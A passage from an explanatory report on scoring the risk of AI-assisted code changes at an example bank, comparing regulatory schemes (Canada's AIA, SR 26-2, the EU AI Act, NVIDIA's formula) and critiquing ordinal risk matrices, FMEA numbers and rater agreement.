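| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy, and carry up to 77 points. If a project earns at least 80% of them, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level, and the directive attaches duties to each level. Three of the duties that vary are:

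| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | 
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person decides |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person decides, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

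A department can also meet the peer-review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must consult its lawyers, test the system, monitor the outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions at every level.

A project with 98 risk points, or 58% of the maximum, starts at Level III. With 61 mitigation points (79%), it gets no deduction. With 62 (81%), its score falls to 83.3, or 49%, and it drops to Level II, where the system may make the final decision without a person. A single mitigation point can therefore remove the most important control. Raising mitigation from 62 to the full 77 points lowers the score no further. A gradual deduction would avoid the jump between 61 and 62 points, though it would be slightly harder to explain.

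Under the tool's weights, data can also add more points than impact. A system with the highest possible scores for impact and decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be only Level II. The tool has no rule that sets a higher minimum level for such a system. This is an extreme case, because a system with serious effects usually handles personal data and collects points in other areas.

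A bigger concern is that the Secretariat tells staff who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. If 10 of a project's 50 risk points (30%, Level II) come from questions that a less informed team couldn't answer, that team would report 40 points (24%, Level I). A department that buys a system from a secretive supplier could therefore get a lower score than one that built the same system itself. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, missing evidence counts against the software, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells uncertain assessors to choose the higher rating. Either rule would be safer for the bank to follow.

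The tool handles the loop between scores and controls better, because carrying out the duties that a level requires doesn't change the level without a new assessment. However, departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes live, and by then some of the measures they added may count towards the 80%. A project could then drop to a level that no longer requires all of those measures.

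One of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system that helps manage the workload for Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. The system lets staff prioritize active claims. If a client asks about their file, an officer goes ahead and recalculates the claim.

The system got 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, which would be 18% and 38% of the current maximums. The mitigation score was far too low for a deduction, so the final score stayed at 30 and the system was Level I. At that level, the directive requires no peer review and no notice to clients. The low level seems reasonable if the system only changes the order of work. But the safeguard depends partly on clients asking about their files, and people who don't know about the system have less reason to ask.

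Scores from different years are also hard to compare. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so the same system could get a different percentage today. For the same reason, the bank should record the version of its scoring rules with every score.

### What financial supervisors expect

American bank supervisors have long expected stricter checks on more important models. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula for predicting which borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which banks had used since 2011.

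Under SR 26-2, a bank can vary the timing and scope of validation with the model's risk, according to KPMG (2026). The guidance has no scoring formula. KPMG notes that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but will if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance applies to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets and covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

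The SR 26-2 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, in the agencies' words, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Davis Polk reports that the agencies promised to request information on banks' use of AI, including these systems, "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

Banks are still expected to control what the guidance excludes. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, points to the next sentence of the same footnote, under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. An article in American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to work out the details themselves. The complaint is fair, but the lack of detail also gives a bank a reason to write its own scoring scheme and keep evidence that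 the scheme works.

If the example bank uses a conventional statistical model to approve loans, that model is in scope but the coding agent is not. When the agent edits the approval threshold, an excluded tool changes how the bank uses a covered model. It makes sense to put the edit through the same checks as a person's edit because, as Kang stresses, the bank is responsible for live code no matter who wrote it.

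Supervisors elsewhere have been less inclined to leave new kinds of AI out. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover generative AI and agents as well as older methods. Financial firms would rate each use of AI on three dimensions:

- Impact is the effect on the firm, its customers and others if the AI goes wrong.
- Complexity covers how intricate or novel the technology is.
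- Reliance is how far the firm depends on the AI, including how much it acts without people.

Complexity is at best indirect evidence about two of the bank's factors, because a complex system may be more likely to fail and its owners may know less about how it could fail. Reliance mixes autonomy with criticality. A firm may depend heavily on a tool that a person checks at every step, or hardly at all on one that runs unsupervised. The bank would lose useful information if it merged its ratings into these three.

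Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, will apply Guideline E-23 to AI, machine-learning and traditional models from May 2027. Each institution must rate the risk of its models using factors such as financial importance, complexity, autonomy, data reliability and effects on customers, and then match its oversight to the rating. Institutions design their own rating schemes.

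Kang finds the same gap in a wider set of rules and frameworks, which call for oversight in proportion to risk but don't explain how to achieve it when software developers use AI. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy is more specific, requiring human participation or oversight whenever AI is used to approve credit, open accounts, or approve deposits, withdrawals or transfers. A bank can apply that rule without a risk score if it can reliably identify the tasks covered.

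### The EU's list of uses

The EU AI Act is the largest scheme that works from lists. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It treats other systems as high-risk if they are safety components of certain regulated products, or if their purpose is on a list that includes hiring, exam grading and judging creditworthiness. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main requirement is to disclose that they are AI. The Act places few requirements on most of the rest.

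Firms don't add up points to find an AI system's risk class. A system that assesses loan applicants is high-risk even if it is accurate, easy to check and closely supervised. Systems on the high-risk list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do only a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people.

Before adding a use to the list, the European Commission has to consider how severe and likely the harm is, how autonomously the system acts, and how easily people can reverse the outcome. It therefore weighs these factors once for a whole class of systems, whereas the bank weighs them for every artifact.

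Assigning risk classes from a list makes the result predictable and harder to game, because a project manager can't escape the high-risk class by arguing one rating down from 4 to 3. But the list ignores differences within a class and can omit dangerous work. At the bank, an AI system that assesses borrowers is high-risk, so even a trivial correction to it is a change to a high-risk system. The agent that writes the deletion script is not on the list, although a mistake in the script could permanently destroy records.

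*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* complains that the Act fails to consider agentic AI because it predates the spread of agents. This is only partly right, since judging creditworthiness is a listed use whether an agent or an older kind of model does it. The complaint is stronger for general-purpose agents, whose purpose can change from one task to the next.

Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. The EU has postponed their starting dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). A summary by the Council of the European Union gives the earlier dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

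### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

Few AI developers publish an arithmetic risk score, but NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases its own models, does. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company rates its products and how it would rate a frontier model, defined as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence. According to the paper, NVIDIA wasn't developing one at the time.

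The company first rates each model from MR1 to MR5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy. The highest of the three ratings becomes the model's overall category. A text-generating agent for financial services would get MR2 for both use and capabilities, but if it acted without user approval, it would get MR5 for autonomy and therefore MR5 overall.

At MR1 and MR2, engineers document their evaluation results. At MR3, they also document the safeguards and review them periodically. MR4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit, and at MR5 an independent committee must approve the assessment. Restricting what the model may be used for can lower the category, but ordinary safeguards can't. This distinction is sensible because a filter may fail, while a model without access to a database has no way to delete its data.

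The detailed assessment then scores each hazard:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4. Each of the other four ratings is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for harm that lasts longer, starts faster, is harder to detect or is harder to predict. The score is frequency multiplied by two sums of two ratings each, which Simkin and colleagues call severity and observability. It ranges from 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 to 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

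The severity factor has no term for how much harm occurs or how many people suffer it. Suppose the deletion script has a low probability of failing (2). The loss would be permanent (2) and instantaneous (2), and the fault would be latent (2) with a predictability rating of 1. The score is 2 × 4 × 3 = 24. A faulty log message could also write wrong lines instantly and permanently, so with the same frequency and observability ratings it would score 24 too.

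The paper's own example doesn't fit the formula. In a template for recording the spread of disinformation, the risk is 49 before safeguards and 5 after them. No combination of the published ratings gives 49; the nearest possible scores on either side are 48 and 64. If 48 was intended, reducing it to 5 would require the template's three safeguards to cut frequency from the highest band to the lowest and also improve the ratings for speed of onset and detectability. That would be a large effect for a filter that blocks toxic prompts, and the template gives no evidence for it. The numbers may be placeholders, but they show how easily a template can record a large reduction without evidence.

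Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, raise the more basic objection that they couldn't tell how NVIDIA's staff arrive at a rating for frequency, duration or anything else. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. NVIDIA scored 16% overall, close to the median of 18%. The researchers praised the company for breaking severity into parts and adding observability, but gave it 0% both for defining a risk-modelling method and for having outsiders validate its risk models.

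They use "risk model" to mean a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, with evidence about each step. Without one, two engineers could give the same hazard very different scores and have no way to settle the disagreement. Simkin and colleagues partly anticipate this. They concede that the exact score for a single risk gives little insight and say that comparisons between models and types of risk are more valuable. But comparisons also depend on the ratings. If one team rates a hazard "low probability" and another rates it "medium", the formula will rank it differently for each team.

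The SaferAI assessment has some of the same weaknesses. Its percentages depend on chosen weights and on scores that the researchers acknowledge involve subjective judgement. They also acknowledge that a company's documents may not reflect its practice. However, they publish a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores, so NVIDIA can dispute any of them.

Stelling and colleagues also found no stated limit on how much risk NVIDIA will accept. They note that the company could easily set a maximum score after safeguards, but that an abstract number would need justification. They would prefer a limit on the probability of a concrete loss. For the deletion script, the bank could list each step from a wrong date comparison to a missing customer record, estimate how often the test run and the backup would stop the error, and state how many lost records a year it will tolerate.

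## What does arithmetic on ratings mean?

NVIDIA's formula adds and multiplies ratings as if they were measurements, and so do most of the scores described so far. The objection to this has four steps:

1. Ratings give only an order, not the size of the gaps.
2. Any other set of numbers that keeps the order therefore describes the artifacts equally well.
3. Sums and products can rank the artifacts differently when the numbers change.
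4. So a ranking by sum or product partly reflects the choice of numbers.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) bases the first step on the work of S. S. Stevens, a psychologist who sorted scales by the operations they support. An ordinal scale, such as places in a race, supports only comparison. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, has equal gaps, so differences are meaningful. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another. An article in the trade magazine *Quality Digest* makes the same point about adding ratings, which requires the distance from 1 to 2 to equal the distance from 2 to 3.

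Some AI risk scores start from a ranking. *CORTEX* bases its likelihood rating on how often each type of failure appears in a database of AI incidents compared with other types. Types in the top quarter get a 5, whether they have twice as many reports as a typical failure or two hundred times as many, and the scheme then multiplies that 5 by impact. By contrast, *AI Harmonics* (2025) adapts the Gini index, a measure of inequality, to ordinal ratings of harm, because the usual version would treat a severity of 3 as three times a severity of 1.

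### The same ratings with new labels

Krisper lists several common ways to number five levels, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both keep the levels in order. The table applies both to the bank's ratings from the earlier comparison of formulas.

| Artifact | Sum, labels 1 to 5 | Sum, doubling labels | Product, labels 1 to 5 | Product, doubling labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion script | 17 | 28 | 432 | 4,096 |
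| Credit threshold | 13 | 35 | 25 | 256 |
| Transfer screen | 12 | 14 | 72 | 128 |
| Log message | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

With labels 1 to 5, the transfer screen's product is higher than the credit threshold's, at 72 to 25. With doubling labels (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the screen gets 4 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 128 and the threshold gets 16 × 16 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 256. The order reverses even though nothing new is known about either artifact. Sums change order as well, since the script's sum is higher than the threshold's with labels 1 to 5 (17 to 13) but lower with doubling labels (28 to 35).

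Even the direction of the numbering can matter. Some organisations give the worst level a 1, so a lower score means a higher risk. If the bank did this, the threshold's product would be 125 and the screen's 576, and the threshold would again rank as riskier. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in the petroleum magazine JPT of work by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, reports that 5 of the 30 oil-industry papers they surveyed numbered their scales this way.

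Taking the maximum is safer, but only if every factor is relabelled in the same way. If the bank relabelled only difficulty of checking as 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, the script's maximum would rise from 4 to 6 and exceed the threshold's 5. Using the maximum therefore means assuming that a 5 for impact is as bad as a 5 for difficulty of checking. If-then rules avoid this problem because they refer to levels without doing arithmetic on them.

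Despite this objection, a sum of equally weighted factors sometimes predicts outcomes well. The bank can only find out whether its own sum does by checking it against recorded outcomes. Without those records, it can't defend the threshold's place in the queue by pointing to the arithmetic.

### Cox's results on risk matrices

Many organisations use a *risk matrix*, a table with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a risk level such as low, medium or high in each cell. In 2008, the risk analyst Anthony Cox showed that these matrices have serious problems of their own, even though they seem to avoid the arithmetic.

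Very different risks can share a cell in a risk matrix. JPT describes a matrix whose top category covers every loss above $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, about what BP lost from the Macondo oil-well blowout, would get the same rating as a loss of just over $20 million.

A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. In an example of Cox's that Krisper repeats, one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Under an older edition of the US military's safety standard, both leaks arguably count as "frequent", but the small one is negligible in severity and gets a medium risk level, while the large one gets a high level. The small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times the other's total. The top frequency category has no upper limit, so weekly and hourly events both fall into it.

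Cox's most worrying result concerns risks where likelihood falls as severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain it in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* with a four-cell matrix. The matrix rates a risk high if its likelihood and severity are both high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

Suppose the bank counts a likelihood above 50% as high and a loss above £500,000 as high. Suppose also that likelihood and loss trade off exactly, so that the likelihood as a fraction and the loss in millions of pounds always add up to 0.75. Three such faults would be:

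| Fault | Likelihood | Loss if it happens | Risk level in the matrix | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | £350,000 | Low | £140,000 |
| B | 10% | £650,000 | Medium | £65,000 |
| C | 70% | £50,000 | Medium | £35,000 |

Fault A has the lowest level and the largest expected loss. The same reversal holds along the whole line, where every low fault has an expected loss of at least £125,000 and every medium fault has less. Using the matrix to compare a low fault with a medium one would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas tossing a coin would be right half the time.

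Such trade-offs are probably common, because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst harms, which makes those harms rarer. The bank's credit threshold, for example, has the top rating for impact and the lowest for likelihood. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox says that matrices can still be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the worry on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, yet the matrix ranked the observed infections correctly across risk levels. Its "low" level covered a thousandfold range of risk. To find a ranking error, the researchers had to generate extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these cases, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, as medium, but rated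 a real virus with an observed risk of 3 as low. The researchers concluded that the practical problem was limited in this case and that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Twelve infections are too few to show how often the problem arises elsewhere, but the result suggests that a negative correlation alone doesn't necessarily make a matrix useless.

### The risk priority number

Engineers have argued about the same arithmetic for years in *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a product or process can fail. The team rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection, where 10 means that checks are least likely to find it. The product of the three is the *risk priority number*:

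risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The number ranges from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900. Lower down, many combinations of ratings share a value. For example, 24 combinations give a value of 120.

Quality Digest (2020) gives an alarming example of such a tie. A failure rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection scores 240, and so does one rated 3, 8 and 10. The first can kill a customer, though checks will catch most cases, while the second is at worst a minor annoyance. Older practice dealt with this through a floor rule that required attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score.

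The product also responds unevenly to changes in the ratings. Raising occurrence from 1 to 2 doubles it, while raising occurrence from 9 to 10 adds only 11%. Small uncertainties in the ratings also compound. If a team rates all three factors 5 but could be off by one point in either direction on each, the product could be anywhere from 64 to 216.

The car industry gradually gave up the risk priority number. *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), a manual from the American industry group AIAG for suppliers to Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, advised against using the number as the main measure of risk or setting thresholds on it. AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, then wrote a joint handbook that replaces the number with a rating called action priority, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering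 standard, introduced the same method.

Engineers find the action priority by looking up the three ratings in a table that gives severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. They could rename the levels A to J without changing any result. The table still depends on judgement, as the military's software criticality table does, but anyone can inspect and dispute any cell.

The old formula is still used elsewhere, and NVIDIA's score has the same form. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) is a careful recent defence of the formula. It uses the risk priority number to compare ways of checking proton therapy, a cancer treatment that uses beams of protons. Experts rated 44 possible failures, first with no patient-specific checks and then with each of three kinds. Checks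 based on the machine's log files reduced the total by 40.3%, measurements of the radiation dose by 34.7%, and a second dose calculation by 8.5%.

Emert and colleagues accept the objection to multiplying ordinal ratings. They treat the result as a "monotone surrogate score", which should rise with the real risk but doesn't measure it. They compare changes from a common starting point under one set of rating rules, and draw conclusions from broad patterns instead of single scores.

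This claim is more modest, but percentage reductions still depend on the labels. Suppose one check lowers a detection rating from 5 to 3 and another lowers a different detection rating from 3 to 1, with severity and occurrence the same for both. With ordinary labels, both checks reduce the total by the same amount. If the labels double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the first check lowers its rating by 12 and the second by 3, so the first achieves four times the reduction. Log files might therefore lose their lead over measurements under other labels, while the large gap between both and the second calculation looks more likely to remain. Recalculating the totals with several sets of labels would be an easy way to check.

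### Why uncertainty is a poor multiplier

The bank also multiplies by uncertainty, which causes a separate problem. Likelihood and impact are both parts of an expected loss, but uncertainty describes how well anyone knows that loss.

Suppose the bank multiplies only likelihood, impact and uncertainty for two new scripts. The first has failed in 40 of 400 runs, and each failure costs £1 million. It scores 4 × 4 × 1 = 16. The second would cost £10,000 if it failed. The raters' middle estimate of its chance of failure is 0.5%, but they have little evidence and think the chance could be anywhere from 0.01% to 15%. The second script also scores 16, from 2 × 2 × 4.

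With a failure rate between 7% and 13%, the first script's expected loss per run is between £70,000 and £130,000. The second's is between £1 and £1,500, with a middle estimate of £50. The lowest figure for the first is more than 45 times the highest for the second.

The product can even fall when the expected loss rises. If many test runs showed that the second script fails 10% of the time, its expected loss would rise from £50 to £1,000. Its likelihood rating would rise from 2 to 4 and its uncertainty rating would fall from 4 to 1, so its score would drop from 16 to 8.

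Reporting a range avoids this, because more evidence narrows the range and moves it toward the values the evidence supports. Krisper goes further and recommends simulating many possible outcomes and plotting the chance that losses will exceed each amount. A single rating hides the rater's uncertainty, since a rater who thinks the chance could be 0.01% or 15% has to choose one level. But somebody has to estimate the ends of each range, and when two ranges overlap, reviewers can't tell from the ranges alone which artifact to open first.

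### Comparisons that survive any relabelling

Defenders of scores can reply that some rankings don't depend on the labels. One artifact *dominates* another if it is at least as bad on every factor and worse on at least one. Any sum with positive weights, any product of positive labels and any maximum will rank the dominating artifact at least as high as the other, even if each factor gets its own new labels.

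At the bank, the deletion script dominates the transfer screen and the log message, and the screen dominates the log message. These three of the six comparisons are safe. The credit threshold is worse than the others on criticality and impact but has the lowest rating for likelihood, so it neither dominates nor is dominated, and dominance leaves its place in the ranking open.

Comparing two artifacts factor by factor settles fewer cases as the number of factors grows. If ratings from 1 to 5 were random and independent, one artifact would be at least as bad as the other on every factor in 68% of pairs with two factors, but in only about 16% with five. Real factors tend to overlap, which should make clear comparisons more common, but adding factors still makes them rarer.

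Dominance is also a good test of hand-written rules, and the ordered rules in Kang's model fail it. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) builds the requirement into weather warnings, so that the warning level can never fall when a hazard becomes more severe or more certain. In its example for heavy rain in Sydney, the forecaster estimates the chances of rainfall exceeding 100 mm, 150 mm and 200 mm. Each estimate falls into a likelihood band with exact limits, such as 10% to 40%, and the service issues the highest of the three resulting warning levels.

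Forecasters should be asked for the chance of "at least this much" rain because separate categories can hide the total risk. Suppose a forecaster treats moderate, severe and extreme rain as separate categories and gives each a 9% chance. All three figures fall below the 10% limit, so there would be no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would trigger a warning.

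The bank could do the same for the deletion script by estimating the chance that it wrongly deletes at least one record, at least 1,000 and at least a million. The rater would no longer have to pick one mistake to imagine, and the estimates would roughly describe the range of possible losses. This makes the tiers consistent, but somebody still has to judge how a small chance of losing a million records compares with a large chance of losing one.

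### Scales with equal ratios

A stronger reply is to dispute the first premise, because some ratings contain more information than a ranking. Suppose likelihood levels 1 to 4 stand for about 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and impact levels 1 to 4 stand for about £1,000, £10,000, £100,000 and £1 million. An artifact rated 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact has an expected loss of 10% × £10,000 = £1,000. One rated 3 for both has an expected loss of 1% × £100,000, which is also £1,000.

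Both pairs of ratings add up to 6. Each rating stands for an amount ten times that of the rating below it, so the ratings work like logarithms, and adding them is equivalent to multiplying the amounts. Multiplying the ratings gives 8 and 9, which wrongly ranks the second artifact higher. The bank should therefore add the ratings or multiply the amounts they stand for, instead of multiplying the ratings.

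This explains why, in the earlier table, the product with doubling labels ranks the four artifacts in the same order as the sum with labels 1 to 5. Both methods assume that one step on any factor multiplies the risk by the same amount.

With proper anchors, the bank can check that assumption. Its likelihood scale starts level 2 at 0.1% and level 5 at 20%, so levels 2 to 4 cover a 200-fold range. If the steps were equal, each would multiply the likelihood by about 5.8, and levels 3 and 4 would start near 0.6% and 3.4%. If each step in impact is tenfold, a step in likelihood should count about three-quarters as much as a step in impact, and managers who disagree about the weights could check them against the sizes of the steps.

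*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes bands of this kind for advanced AI, each covering an order of magnitude, because there is seldom enough history to support precise probabilities. Logarithmic scales may also help explain why the blood-infection matrix, which used them on both axes, worked better than Cox's example.

How well this reply works depends on the factors. The bank could anchor the three parts of an expected loss: the chance that the artifact is wrong, the chance that checks miss the error, and the harm that follows. But criticality overlaps with harm, and uncertainty belongs in the range around the estimate. The sum of all five ratings therefore can't represent an expected loss, however carefully the bank words each level.

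Steps in published scales are often uneven, too. Krisper describes the three ratings in ISO 26262, the car-safety standard, as logarithmic, which would justify adding them. But the examples for exposure go from a few times a year to once a month or more, and then to almost every drive. For someone who drives daily, exposure rises roughly threefold at the first step and thirtyfold at the second.

Even perfect steps leave some error, because each level covers a range of values. If each level spans a factor of ten, two artifacts with the same ratings on both factors can differ in risk by a factor of almost 100. A higher total guarantees a higher expected loss only if the totals differ by at least two points, or three points when there are three factors.

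### Sorting instead of ranking

The bank may not need an exact ranking. If the senior engineer has time to review two of the four artifacts, the bank only needs to know which two rank highest. The deletion script is in the top two under all four methods in the table, and the log message never is. The other artifact in the top two is the credit threshold under three methods and the transfer screen under one. So the labels affect one review slot, though they change the order of the full list more often.

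This helps most when artifacts are far from a cut-off. Changing the labels can still move an artifact near a cut-off into another tier, so the bank could recalculate the tiers with a few sets of labels and have someone look more closely at any artifact whose tier changes.

Cox set similar requirements for risk matrices, as Krisper explains. Every risk in the highest class should be larger than every risk in the lowest, and a small change in likelihood or severity shouldn't move a risk directly between those two classes. Risks in the same class should also be roughly equal, but ordinal scales make full consistency impossible.

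Even a matrix that meets only the achievable conditions can rate a severe outcome as low risk. Krisper reproduces a five-by-five matrix with evenly spaced levels in which everything in the lowest likelihood row is low risk, however severe, because its likelihood could be close to zero. The credit threshold would therefore go in the lowest class, while the floor rule suggested earlier puts it in at least the second-highest tier. The bank can still defend the floor as protection against a loss it couldn't recover from, even when the expected loss is small.

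## Do raters agree, and are their inputs true?

A score can guide oversight only if two competent people would give an artifact roughly the same ratings. If a colleague of the senior engineer rated the same deletion script 2 for impact instead of 4, its sum would fall from 17 to 15 and it would leave the top tier.

Some of the best evidence on agreement comes from computer security. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four software flaws each. The researchers chose common types of flaw and focused on three of the eight ratings in the CVSS formula, because experienced users said these three often cause arguments. The results probably exaggerate how much raters disagree about CVSS as a whole.

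For one of the three ratings, Scope, raters judge whether a flaw can harm components beyond the one that contains it, which is similar to judging criticality. For each of five flaws, about 60% of raters said no and 40% said yes. One participant compared people's opinions to coin tosses.

Raters also disagreed about whether an attack needs the victim to do something. One flaw let an attacker store malicious code on a web page, where it ran whenever somebody visited. Only 58% of raters said that this attack depends on the victim's actions. The official examples count visiting the page as an action, but many raters apparently didn't know that.

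Many participants also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. When 59 participants rated two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the raters hadn't simply become stricter.

People who rely on a published score may never see this variation. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), which compares CVSS scores from different publishers, notes that users typically accept a score without checking whether the analysts have finished.

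### How much of the agreement is luck?

The simplest measure is the share of artifacts that two raters put in the same tier, but this share can be high by chance when most artifacts are harmless. Suppose two raters sort 100 of the bank's artifacts into low and high risk. They agree that 90 are low risk and 2 are high risk. They disagree about the other 8, and each rater calls four of those high. They agree on 92% of the artifacts, but each of them calls 94 artifacts low, so they would agree on about 89% if they assigned their labels at random.

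Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' kappa is only 0.29, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The low figure is fair, because the raters agreed on only two of the ten artifacts that at least one of them called high.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) reports how closely two assessors agreed when they separately rated 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). They gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases, differed by one level in 11, and by two levels in one. Given how often each assessor used each level, they would have matched 32% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 0.41.

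This version of kappa gives a disagreement between 0 and 1 the same penalty as one between 0 and 3. Weighted versions penalise larger gaps more. For the same 30 cases, kappa is 0.58 if the penalty grows in proportion to the gap and 0.73 if it grows with the square of the gap. A bank that runs its own test should choose the version before it sees the ratings, or it will be tempted to report the highest kappa.

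Giving raters credit for near misses makes sense only if near misses have little effect on the results. In Huang and colleagues' framework, a 0 on an essential control can raise an attack's feasibility to the highest level, and in 7 of the 12 disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other didn't. The researchers argue that one-level differences are unlikely to change the results much. Rerunning the rules with the second assessor's ratings would test this.

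They also used software to prove that their rules always produce an answer and that a stronger control never makes an attack look more feasible. These proofs are useful, and the ordered rules in Kang's coding-agent model would have failed a similar check. But the proofs hold whatever ratings go in, so they can't show that the ratings are right.

Wunder and colleagues use Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random answers would produce. A 60–40 split on a yes-or-no question is nearly as spread out as a coin toss, which is why all five coefficients for Scope are below 0.1. The coefficient is also lower when raters choose options that are further apart. It was 0.33 when about 70% of raters chose one option and 30% chose an option two steps away, but 0.75 when about 60% chose one option and nearly 30% chose its neighbour.

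### Tests of scores for AI

The most encouraging result is in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. It tests AIVSS, a score that combines CVSS ratings with ten factors about AI agents. Eight people, half from universities and half from industry, completed two practice examples and then gave the individual ratings for 15 threats each. The researchers calculated severity bands from these ratings. Pairs of raters matched on the band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of the 120 results matched the original rater's band.

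The chance-corrected statistics are less clear. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98, while Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Both count near misses as partial agreement, but Gwet's coefficient assumes much less agreement by chance when one label dominates. In the example with 100 artifacts, Gwet's coefficient would be 0.91 and Cohen's kappa 0.29. The lower end of the interval for alpha is compatible with only moderate agreement, so the AC2 of 0.98 is not enough on its own to establish strong agreement.

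These raters still seem to have agreed much better than the CVSS users did, perhaps partly because the test measured agreement on final bands. Two people can differ on several of the 21 ratings and still reach the same band, whereas Wunder and colleagues looked at single ratings that they expected to cause trouble. The bank should test agreement on both bands and single ratings, because a floor rule can depend on one rating.

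Other schemes offer less evidence. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) replace broad judgements about likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors, such as the sensitivity of the data and the number of past security incidents. They expect this to make assessors more consistent, but they report no agreement test and say the framework still needs empirical validation. Under their rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one level for each relevant factor. Assessors still have to decide which factors are relevant, and if one counts two more than another, their ratings will be two levels apart.

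RiskRubric, a rating system from the Cloud Security Alliance that is expanding from AI models to agents, relies on automated evaluators. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) says that each evaluator must give stable scores "within reasonable bounds" when it retests the same target. The announcement doesn't define those bounds or give any agreement figures. It introduces a confidence index based on how many evaluators contributed to a score. If the index only counts evaluators, it will be higher for three that give 30, 60 and 90 than for two that give 59 and 61.

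### Language models as raters

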